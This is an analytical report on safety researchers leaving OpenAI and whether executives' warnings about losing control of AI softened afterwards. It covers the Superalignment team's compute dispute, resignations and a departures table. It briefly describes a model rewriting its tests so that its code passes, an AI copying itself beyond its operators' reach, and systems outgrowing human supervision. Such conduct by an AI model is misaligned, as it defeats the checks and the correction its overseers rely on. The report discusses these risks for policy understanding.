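# Departures of AI safety researchers and what AI company leaders say about losing control of AI

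## What is the claim, and how could employees shape what executives say?

Since 2024, many of the people who worked on keeping advanced AI under human control have left OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and some have left its competitors. Several gave public warnings as they left. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, signed a warning about the risk of human extinction from AI. OpenAI's warnings of this kind became softer and rarer after that year.

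One explanation for why executives spoke less about losing control of AI is that the people who pressed them on it had left or lost influence. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, made a related argument in May 2024 in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*. He read a run of resignations as a sign of "a seismic shift inside OpenAI". The claim here is narrower than his because it concerns what the company's leaders said rather than how the company acted, and it is easier to check because their statements are dated.

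Testing the claim requires distinguishing three kinds of danger. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. If a company trains a model to write software that passes a set of tests, and the model learns to rewrite the tests instead, the model is misaligned, though at this scale the problem is a nuisance. Salib considered every advanced system available in 2024 misaligned to some degree, and thought the danger was limited only because GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, was mediocre at hacking.

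Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. For example, if an AI program copied itself onto computers its operators do not own, switching off the original would not stop the copies. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, as when a model follows a user's instructions to help make a pathogen.

An executive can talk about danger regularly and mention only misuse, so counting how often executives say "risk" would miss the change that the claim describes. The difference between misuse and loss of control also matters commercially. A company can address worries about misuse by refusing some requests and vetting some customers, while a serious worry about loss of control raises the question of whether to build the system at all.

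### Two versions of the claim

In the simpler version of the claim, the concerned employees left and nobody who shared their worries replaced them. If so, executives' language should stay steady until the departures and soften afterwards, and it should soften less at companies that kept such employees.

In the other version, the researchers stayed at the company but lost influence. Executives' language should then soften while the researchers are still employed, and there should be other signs of lost influence, such as refused resources or decisions made without them. Jan Leike's account of his resignation in May 2024 is evidence of this kind. Leike had co-led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up to control future superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work) and dissolved when he left. According to Salib, Leike wrote that for months his team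 had been "struggling for compute", the computing power it needed for its research. If that is right, the team had lost influence before anyone resigned, and measuring changes in executives' language from the date of the resignation would start too late.

People who lose influence often leave because of it, so the two versions can describe the same person a few months apart. They differ in whether executives' language changed before or after the resignation.

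Neither version is the only possible explanation for the departures. Salib considers several innocent ones. OpenAI might have worked out how to make its systems safe or concluded that it would never build dangerous ones, or its staff might have come to disagree in good faith. He finds the first two implausible because Sutskever and Leike had the skills to move to other well-paid work at the company if safety research had become obsolete. He thinks good-faith disagreement is possible but does not excuse disbanding the team within a year of its launch.

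He also offers a commercial explanation, which is harder to dismiss. Companies with dangerous products tend to conceal the danger once someone might hold them accountable, and by 2024 OpenAI had a soaring valuation and faced the prospect of regulation. On this account, commercial pressure both changed what executives said and drove out the staff, so the departures did not cause the change. Both explanations fit much the same sequence of events, so OpenAI's timeline cannot show which is right. A company under similar commercial pressure whose concerned staff stayed would be a better test.

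### What executives said from 2015 to June 2023

Altman was warning about superhuman machine intelligence before he and others launched OpenAI. In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, under the heading "Why you should fear machine intelligence", he called it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to arrive but less likely to kill everyone.

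He described misalignment, although he did not use the word. He wrote that a machine could wipe people out without being evil, because it might be pursuing some other goal for which human resources were useful. He compared this to people washing their hands without wishing the bacteria ill. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often reach their goals "in unpredicted ways". He also thought that if software could improve itself, progress might look slow and then speed up sharply, so that "things could get out of control very quickly".

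OpenAI had no employees at the time, so none can have given Altman these ideas. But other people did shape the post. He had planned to write only about what to do, and added the part on why to be afraid after a few people read his drafts. In the second part, he thanked seven readers and singled out Dario Amodei, who later worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. He also distinguished people misusing machine intelligence from what he called the "accident" case, in which the machine itself acts unpredictably.

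Altman's best-known remark on the subject dates from January 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. In StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), an audience member asked him for his best and worst cases. Altman answered that the bad case "is like lights out for all of us". Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*, places the remark at a venture-capital event in San Francisco on 12 January and quotes it in slightly tidier wording.

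Altman then said, in a passage people seldom quote, that he worried more about "an accidental misuse case in the short term". He began to describe someone getting hold of a very powerful system, then broke off to say that it was not as if "the AI wakes up and decides to be evil". He thought traditional AI safety thinkers revealed more about themselves than they meant to when they imagined what such a system would be like. He still called it "impossible to overstate the importance of AI safety and alignment work", and wanted much more of it. But he had already turned from loss of control towards misuse in the answer that made him famous as a pessimist, a shift one might have expected only after the departures of 2024.

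The company's prepared texts that spring were more direct. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February, Altman (2023) described how OpenAI meant to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. He warned that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world" and promised that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential, even though some people in the field thought them fictitious.

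Altman then wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023) with two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive," they argued. They proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful AI projects. They also raised the idea of an agreement among leading developers to cap the yearly growth in AI capability. This was an early form of what executives now call pacing, or deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up. They conceded that making a superintelligence safe was "an open research question".

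The three authors were careful to limit what they conceded, and their frank language about future machines did little harm to the current product. They considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies and wanted no licences or audits for models below a high threshold of capability. They also thought that stopping superintelligence altogether would be "unintuitively risky and difficult".

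Eight days later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Sutskever also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed, but leaders from Meta did not. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatures.

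The sentence is weaker evidence about loss of control than its fame suggests. It does not describe how extinction would happen, so a person who feared only terrorists with AI-designed viruses could have signed it honestly. Altman's 2015 post and the February text are better starting points for a comparison, because in both he described a system acting against human interests.

The simpler version of the claim fits this early period poorly. Several employees, many of whom worked on safety, left OpenAI in 2021 over what Bove, relaying a colleague's reporting, calls "cultural and strategic shifts". Yet two years later OpenAI's leaders were publishing some of their starkest warnings, so the departures did not by themselves quieten them. Perhaps enough concerned people remained, including Sutskever, to make up for the loss.

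### Four routes from staff to executive speech

For the claim to be true, employees must be able to affect what a chief executive says in public. They can do this in at least four ways, each of which leaves different evidence.

Drafting is the easiest form of influence to document. At the end of *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI thanked Miles Brundage, Jade Leung, Anna Makanju, John Schulman, Helen Toner and Wojciech Zaremba. Toner sat on the company's board and the others worked there. The February text had a longer list that included both board members and outsiders. Two of the outsiders, Paul Christiano and Jack Clark, had worked at OpenAI and left, so leaving the company did not necessarily end a person's access to its drafts. But an acknowledgment shows only that someone read a text, and even a reader who gets a sentence changed may not have persuaded the person who signs it.

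If employees' help with drafting mattered a great deal, their departures should have affected prepared documents more than live answers. Two examples from 2023 loosely fit that idea, though they are a small sample and cover different subjects. Altman, speaking off the cuff in January, moved to misuse within a sentence. The May document, which at least nine people wrote or commented on, based its argument on existential risk.

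Executives also depend on staff for what they know. In the January interview, StrictlyVC asked what had given Altman the confidence to release his products, and he described an internal process in which people "try to break things and study impacts", as well as testing by outsiders. A chief executive who hears every week from the people running those tests has new and specific things to say about misbehaving models, and may stop talking about the subject, without deciding to, if they no longer brief him. This influence is probably important, but it is almost impossible to observe because companies do not publish the memos.

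Employees can also threaten to leave or to speak out. These threats carry weight if the company needs the employees and would struggle to replace them, and a public statement of concern is an easy concession for it to make. The threat to speak out also depends on what employees' contracts allow them to say after they leave. Talking frankly about danger helps with hiring as well. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) warned that superintelligence could lead to "human extinction" and also invited researchers to apply for jobs. A company that stops trying to attract such researchers loses one of its reasons to talk this way.

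The last route is to hold power directly, in a senior post or on the board. OpenAI's non-profit board had unusual authority. It could dismiss the chief executive. Salib explains that it could also declare that the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft and other partners would then lose any further right to its technology. In November 2023 the board tried and failed to remove Altman, and its safety-focused members lost their seats.

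Departures of senior people make it harder to count warnings from executives. Sutskever was an executive himself, so he could warn about superintelligence without having to persuade one to do it. He co-wrote one warning and signed another. When someone like that leaves, the total number of warnings from a company's leadership drops even if none of the remaining leaders has changed a word. That would support the claim, but only weakly, because the drop comes from a change in who is counted. It matters more whether the same people, Altman above all, began to speak differently.

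### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice), and loyalty affects which they choose.

Lowenstein (2025), writing in the *Wall Street Journal*, retells the example of a public school in decline. Affluent families move their children to private schools. The parents who remain try to restore quality by attending board meetings and writing letters, but their complaints have less effect because the school doesn't depend on profit and some of the most influential parents have left. If the same holds at an AI company, then when the employees who care most about misalignment leave first, the pressure on executives falls by more than the number of departures suggests.

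Hirschman's second argument points in the opposite direction. Lederman (2016), in slides for a talk on airline complaints, quotes the passage in which he concedes that the relationship "has now become more complex". Being able to leave makes people less willing to complain, but it makes their complaints more effective because management knows they may leave. At an AI company, a credible threat of resignation can therefore push executives to say more about loss of control. Researchers can no longer make that threat once they have resigned, though their resignation may make a colleague's threat more believable.

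Economists have tested parts of this on customers. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) built a formal model in which complaints are more likely in markets dominated by a few firms, and checked it against tweets to major American airlines. The job market in advanced AI is also concentrated. Salib called OpenAI arguably the best place in the world for a researcher worried about AI risk to work, and he took the resignations so seriously because he would have expected people with that much to lose to stay and argue. But airline passengers are a poor model for scientists who work inside a company and own shares in it, so the airline result is at most a reason to expect argument inside AI companies before departures from them.

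According to the Encyclopedia.com entry on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, whether a threat to leave works depends on who is leaving, when, and how the departure affects the interests of those in charge. A chief executive who needs a researcher to finish the next model will listen to that researcher, but one who has come to see the safety staff as an obstacle may be glad to accept their resignations.

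## What happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team?

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, five weeks after Altman and Sutskever signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the announcement and led the team. They thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade, and they warned that it could lead to human extinction or "the disempowerment of humanity". They also admitted that OpenAI had no solution for steering such a system or "preventing it from going rogue".

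Their reason was that the usual way of training a chatbot depends on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, and Leike and Sutskever expected people to lose that ability once AI systems became much smarter than humans.

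Leike and Sutskever planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to have it work on aligning stronger systems. Before trusting such a system, the team would need ways to check it. They proposed using AI to help people judge the work of other AI, an approach known as scalable oversight, and studying how models behave on tasks that people cannot supervise. They would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside a model. Finally, they would train misaligned models on purpose to test whether their methods detected the misalignment.

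They gave themselves four years, until mid-2027, to solve the core technical problems. They called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not promise success. In a footnote, they added that solving the problem would include convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that they had solved it.

### The promise of 20%

OpenAI's announcement of the Superalignment team contains two versions of its compute promise. Leike and Sutskever opened by writing that OpenAI was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, they added "over the next four years" and said the compute was for solving superintelligence alignment. There they also called the team the company's "chief basic research bet" and said they expected many other teams to contribute.

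Both versions refer to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of what it might own later. The difference is large for a company that keeps buying chips. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by that July. The pledge would be 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread it evenly. If its supply then grew to 500 units a year, the annual share for alignment would be 1%.

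The versions differ over who would get the compute. The opening lines suggested it would go to the new team. Under the longer version, OpenAI could give part of it to other teams, provided they worked on aligning superintelligence. That version did not obviously cover safety work in general. Leike and Sutskever listed the company's work on current models, misuse and bias separately, and wrote that the new team's work would be in addition to that.

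Leike sounded pleased at the time. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted his tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount". He also wrote that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one, so whatever happened to Superalignment would affect most of the company's alignment specialists.

In December 2023 the team released a paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for people supervising a superintelligence. But a source told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that a shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

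Kahn published his investigation in Fortune on 21 May 2024, days after the team ceased to exist. His six sources, all familiar with its work, stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI or both. All six said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's compute came from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

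Between those reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, to start new projects. The sources said management routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

It is unclear whether this broke the promise, because OpenAI seems never to have settled how the 20% would be spread over the four years. One source told Kahn that the team had no clear way to calculate it. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. In the last case, OpenAI could have given the team very little until the middle of 2026 and still kept its promise. Kahn's evidence covers less than one year of the four-year pledge, so it does not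 fully support his headline claim that OpenAI "never delivered" the compute.

Even if OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute later, it had little reason to refuse the team's requests for some of it early, unless chips were scarce or managers ranked other work higher. Chips may well have been scarce for everyone. Kahn gives no figures on how often other teams got the extra capacity they asked for, so his reporting cannot show whether OpenAI treated this team worse than the rest.

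### Sutskever after November 2023

Sutskever lost most of his standing at OpenAI in November 2023. He and three other board members voted to remove Altman, and he told Altman himself. Hundreds of employees threatened to quit, and within days Sutskever signed their petition for Altman's return. He testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that this reversal was a "Hail Mary" and that he had believed the company would not survive otherwise, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). He lost his board seat after Altman returned. He kept his title as chief scientist, and some reports said he was leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he never returned to work, no longer directed the team and had no access to its research. When Sutskever left OpenAI, Getahun recalled that Business Insider had described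 him as "in limbo".

His absence hurt the team because, according to Kahn's sources, nobody else on it had enough political capital to win arguments over compute. Five of them said the team had more trouble getting compute after the attempt to remove Altman. One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start.

The disagreement affects the claim about executives' language. If the five are right, the team lost influence mainly from November 2023 onward, about six months before its leaders resigned. If the dissenting source is right, the team was already short of compute while OpenAI was publicly warning of extinction and Sutskever still sat on the board. Strong public language would then have coincided with weak influence over the budget. Both accounts could be partly true, since the shortage could have existed from the beginning and later got worse.

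### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, and Leike and Sutskever had credited him as a contributor to the 2023 announcement. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The first report, The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, relied on one person with knowledge of the matter and did not establish what they allegedly leaked.

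Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the trouble began with a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its algorithms or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He first showed it to colleagues and some leaders, who mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to two or so board members.

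Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported that, according to Aschenbrenner, the leadership was very unhappy about this and he received an official warning from human resources. According to the blogger Zvi's summary of the interview in *OpenAI #8*, human resources also told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

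The alleged leak involved a different text. Aschenbrenner had written what he called a brainstorming document on the safety and security measures AGI would require, and had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. "That's the leak," he said, according to NDTV. He said that people at OpenAI often shared drafts this way and that he had removed anything sensitive.

By his account, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He answered that the company had already publicly announced its four-year goal for solving alignment. He also said OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

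OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking sensitive information, and it did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. Both sides agree that he sent a document outside the company, but they disagree about whether it was sensitive. The only evidence that the memo was a factor in the decision is his own account, and he had an interest in how the story looked. Within two months of leaving, he published a manifesto on the future of AI that went viral, and he later turned it into the investment thesis of a hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025).

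His memo concerned theft by other people, so his dismissal is little direct evidence of how OpenAI treated warnings of misalignment. His account of being questioned shortly before he was fired is more relevant. He said a lawyer asked about his views on AGI, what he had done during the board's revolt, and whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company. Aschenbrenner was one of the very few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and Transformer noted that many of the others who had refused to sign had since left. If he reported the questions accurately, someone in management suspected that the whole team had sided with Sutskever, which would help explain why the team had so much trouble getting compute.

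### Two resignations

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and expressed confidence that its AGI would be "both safe and beneficial". He endorsed the leadership of Altman, Brockman, Murati and Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded him as chief scientist (Hetzner, 2024). The only reason he gave for leaving was a new project that was meaningful to him.

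Sutskever's later testimony casts doubt on that confidence. He told the court in 2026 that he had spent the year before the board's vote compiling evidence of what he saw as Altman's dishonesty, Observer reported. He considered such behaviour "not conducive to any grand goal", including OpenAI's mission of reaching AGI safely. He may have changed his mind between November and May, but he also had financial reasons to be polite. He kept a stake in OpenAI that was worth roughly $7 billion by the time he testified, and under the company's exit contracts in 2024, people who criticised it risked losing their shares. He went on to found Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to develop advanced AI safely, which suggests he may have doubted that OpenAI would do so.

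Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever's announcement, according to Fast Company Middle East, and explained why in a thread on X on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its "core priorities", until they reached a breaking point. Fast Company suggested that his differences with Altman began before the attempt to remove Altman in November, which would mean that those events made an existing quarrel worse.

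He argued that OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, through work on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, robustness against attack, alignment (including that of superintelligence), confidentiality and the effects of AI on society. He thought these problems were hard to get right and feared that OpenAI was not "on a trajectory to get there". Only part of this list concerns loss of control. Security and confidentiality, for example, are largely about keeping people from stealing the technology, which also worried Aschenbrenner.

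Leike then wrote that his team was short of compute. It had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months, he said, and its research was becoming harder and harder to do. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quoted this passage and the thread's most famous one, in which Leike called building smarter-than-human machines "an inherently dangerous endeavor". He wrote that OpenAI was shouldering an enormous responsibility on behalf of humanity, but that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny ...".

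Leike said the compute shortage had lasted months, which fits what five of Kahn's sources said, and that safety culture had been neglected for years. Those years included the spring and summer of 2023, when Altman and his colleagues were publishing their starkest warnings, one of which Leike co-wrote. If his account is fair, OpenAI's public statements in 2023 were a poor guide to its priorities, even while he and Sutskever were there to influence the company.

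He also considered the company "long overdue in getting incredibly serious about the implications of AGI" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He ended by telling the remaining employees to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with the gravity their work deserved. He believed they could still change the culture and was counting on them to do it. In Hirschman's terms, he combined exit with voice and urged those who stayed to use voice too.

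The team's two leaders gave opposite public verdicts on OpenAI in the same week. Leike's deserves more weight because it was specific, Kahn's sources supported the part about compute, and Leike gained little by annoying a company in which departing employees usually held shares. But he was a party to the dispute, since he had wanted more resources and had not got them, and leaders of other teams might have made similar complaints about their budgets.

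### OpenAI's replies

Altman replied first. He wrote that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it", according to the Milwaukee Independent, and promised a longer post. On the Friday Leike posted his thread, OpenAI also confirmed that it had disbanded the Superalignment team and was integrating the members across its research, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. The team had about 25 people left.

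Altman and Brockman both signed the longer post, which appeared on Saturday. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* has the full text. They thanked Leike and defended the company's record. They said OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's potential benefits and harms, called for international governance before such calls were popular, and helped pioneer the testing of AI systems for catastrophic risks. It had also worked hard to release GPT-4 safely, and had since kept improving its models' behavior and its monitoring of abuse. They accepted that "the future is going to be harder than the past" and that safety work would have to match the stakes of each new model. OpenAI had adopted a set of procedures called the Preparedness Framework in 2023 to make this work more systematic.

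Altman and Brockman expected users to move from exchanging text with a single model to using systems of several models and tools that could act on their behalf. They believed OpenAI could deliver these systems safely, but only after "an enormous amount of foundational work", including considering what the systems connect to during training and solving hard problems such as scalable oversight. In response to the charge that OpenAI put products first, they wrote that they did not know when the systems would reach the company's safety bar and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

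They argued that because nobody could imagine every future scenario, OpenAI needed a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, world-class security, and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They said the company would continue safety research on different timescales and keep working with governments. "There's no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI," they wrote, but they thought empirical understanding could help.

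Much of this is reasonable. Nobody has a superintelligence to experiment on, and researchers who work alongside the people building the next model may find its faults sooner than a separate group would. Leike and Sutskever had themselves expected many teams to contribute and had wanted to study the problem on existing models. Their plan also included scalable oversight, so Altman and Brockman were keeping part of the team's agenda.

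But learning from each release works only if people can see a failure and recover from it. Leike and Sutskever had set up the team because they expected people to become unable to supervise much smarter systems, in which case the feedback could be missing or come too late. Kahn read the post as a shift towards testing models in development, with much less emphasis on how to make more powerful future models safe. Leike had asked for more work on future models, so on Kahn's reading his former employers disagreed with him, although they thanked him for his concern.

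Integrating the team's members into other groups also doesn't address the complaint about compute. Scattered researchers no longer have their own team leaders to ask for computing time and protest when managers refuse it, so they have to persuade managers who want the same chips for something else. Altman and Brockman did not mention compute or the 20% in their post, although Leike had raised the shortage a day earlier. They also did not mention superintelligence or extinction, although OpenAI had warned about both when it launched the team ten months earlier.

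That summer, five senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, questioned OpenAI about its safety practices. In a letter published on Schatz's Senate website, they asked what the company was doing to honour its 20% pledge or, if it was not honouring it, what percentage it was dedicating to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He maintained that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety efforts across the company, not for one team.

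Altman repeated this on X the next day. "As we said last july", he wrote, as quoted by NDTV, OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". But in the July 2023 announcement, Leike and Sutskever had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, which they distinguished from work on current products and misuse. They did expect other teams to contribute, which supports Kwon on one point. In Altman's version, testing a chatbot for misuse would count towards the 20%, so OpenAI could keep the promise much more easily, even without using any of the compute to align superintelligence.

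By October 2024, Leike had joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and so had John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left after Leike did (Fortune, 2024). If employees do shape what executives say about loss of control, Anthropic should have gained some of the pressure that OpenAI lost.

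## Who else left OpenAI's safety work, and what replaced their teams?

Some Superalignment researchers stayed at OpenAI after Leike left in May 2024, then resigned one by one. Daniel Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and quit in April 2024. That August, he estimated that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained.

Goldman (2024) published the estimate in *Exodus at OpenAI* after interviewing Kokotajlo. Besides Sutskever and Leike, she named eight researchers who had left, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and the co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo's figures are rough because he had left four months earlier and was counting from outside, though he still had friends doing safety work at the company. He did not publish a list of the 30, so nobody else can check whom he included. He also seems to have counted only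 departures from the original group, not any replacements OpenAI hired.

Twelve people wrote the Superalignment team's December 2023 paper on using weaker models to control stronger ones. At least seven of them had left OpenAI by August 2024, including two whom the company fired. This supports his account, though it covers only one paper.

OpenAI did not dispute the estimate or offer one of its own. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

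Nobody has published how many of OpenAI's other researchers left in the same months, so it is hard to say how unusual the losses were. If 15% of a company's researchers leave in an ordinary year, a group of 30 would lose about three people in eight months, not fourteen. Kokotajlo's figure would be ordinary only if OpenAI lost about 60% of its researchers a year. The safety staff therefore probably left unusually fast, but a group that has just lost its leaders and been broken up would shrink quickly in any field.

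Kokotajlo described the departures as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up". He did not claim to know everyone's reasons, but he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for the consequences. In 2024, prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered such worries overhyped. If these researchers were right, OpenAI lost less than Kokotajlo thought. Either way, the departures could leave executives under less internal pressure to talk about loss of control.

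### Who left and what reasons they gave

The best-known departures from August 2024 to August 2026 were these:

| Left | Person and role | Stated reason | Next post, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | John Schulman, co-founder who led alignment research after Leike | To focus on alignment and hands-on research | Anthropic |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness | Freedom to publish, independence, time for research | AI policy non-profit |
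| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, head of safety systems | To try something new | Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up |
| Late 2024 | Rosie Campbell, policy researcher | No place for her work after her team closed | Eleos AI, a non-profit |
| Late 2024 | Steven Adler, safety researcher | Warned about the race to AGI | AI safety non-profit |
| September 2025 | Tom Cunningham, economist | Research was turning into advocacy | METR |
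| End of 2025 | Andrea Vallone, head of model policy | None reported | Anthropic |
| Early 2026 | Ryan Beiermeister, head of product policy | Dismissed; she disputes the company's reason | |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, researcher | Advertising in ChatGPT | |
| July 2026 | Joshua Achiam, chief futurist | No single reason | |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | Left during a reorganisation | |
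| July 2026 | Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics | None reported | |

Only Adler tied his departure closely to the fear of losing control of AI, though he did not explicitly say this was why he resigned. He announced his departure in January 2025, about two months after he left. He called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*) and argued that no company had yet solved alignment. According to 莊, in the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI再失一名元老！*, he and Brundage later founded a non-profit that presses AI companies to hold to high safety standards.

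Not everyone left in protest. Schulman moved to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, and wrote publicly that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. He may have been generous to old colleagues, but he did not have to raise the subject. Weng gave no grievance either.

In a message to colleagues, Campbell linked her decision to leave to Brundage's departure and the closure of the AGI Readiness team, on which they had both worked. She had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, the possible sentience of digital minds, and the governance of AI systems that act on their own. She was glad that OpenAI had supported this "slightly weird kind of policy research", but could no longer see a place for herself there. She did not accuse the company of recklessness. Closing a team can therefore lead to further resignations even if its members have no new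 complaint.

Hitzig objected to advertising, a concern about how a company treats its users. Vallone's work also concerned users. WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI* reported that her team developed ChatGPT's responses to people in mental health crises. She then joined Leike's team at Anthropic. These issues are serious, but losing every adviser on them would not reduce a chief executive's reasons to talk about AI escaping human control.

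Chloé Bakalar, described in headlines as OpenAI's "head of ethics", left the company in July 2026. OpenAI had not announced her departure when The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) reported it on 11 August. According to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026), she joined in August 2025 after nearly six years at Meta, where she had been chief ethicist. At OpenAI she worked on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and debates about machine consciousness. She was the company's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement, though OpenAI said several of its teams did ethics work. Nobody has reported why she left, so her exit is weak evidence of any dispute about safety.

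Achiam had been at OpenAI for about nine years, starting as an intern in 2017. He said he had been thinking about leaving for a while and now thought it was possible to pursue the company's mission from outside a leading AI company. He had been an unusually direct internal critic. Testifying in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman, he described an argument about AI safety in which Musk called him a jackass in front of colleagues. Some of those colleagues, including Amodei, gave him a golden statue of a donkey, according to 莊.

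Journalists often present these exits as a single series. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. Its list used an admittedly loose definition of safety leadership and included both Vallone and Leike. Such a list shows high turnover, but it exaggerates how many of the people who left had been pressing executives about loss of control.

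Business executives also left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, including its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer, and Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, who left for health reasons but remained an adviser. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed the changes mainly to strategy ahead of an expected initial public offering. One source described them as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams, left in July too. Because OpenAI was replacing so many leaders, the departures of Heidecke, Bakalar and Agarwal do not by themselves show that it was targeting safety staff.

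Stated reasons can also understate a person's fears. Sutskever praised OpenAI's leaders when he left, but gave a court a much darker account two years later. Some of the people who left with bland farewells may have been worried about misalignment without saying so. But assuming they were would be a mistake, because even a polite resignation would then count as evidence of worry, leaving no way to disprove the claim.

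### Brundage, Cunningham and the limits on publishing

Brundage's departure matters more to the claim than most because his job was to advise the people who speak for OpenAI. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he called advising its executives and board on readiness for AGI "essentially my dream job". He was also one of the six people OpenAI thanked for help with *Governance of superintelligence* in May 2023. By the end of October 2024, at least three of those six had left (Brundage, Schulman and former board member Helen Toner), as had Sutskever, one of the three people who wrote the document.

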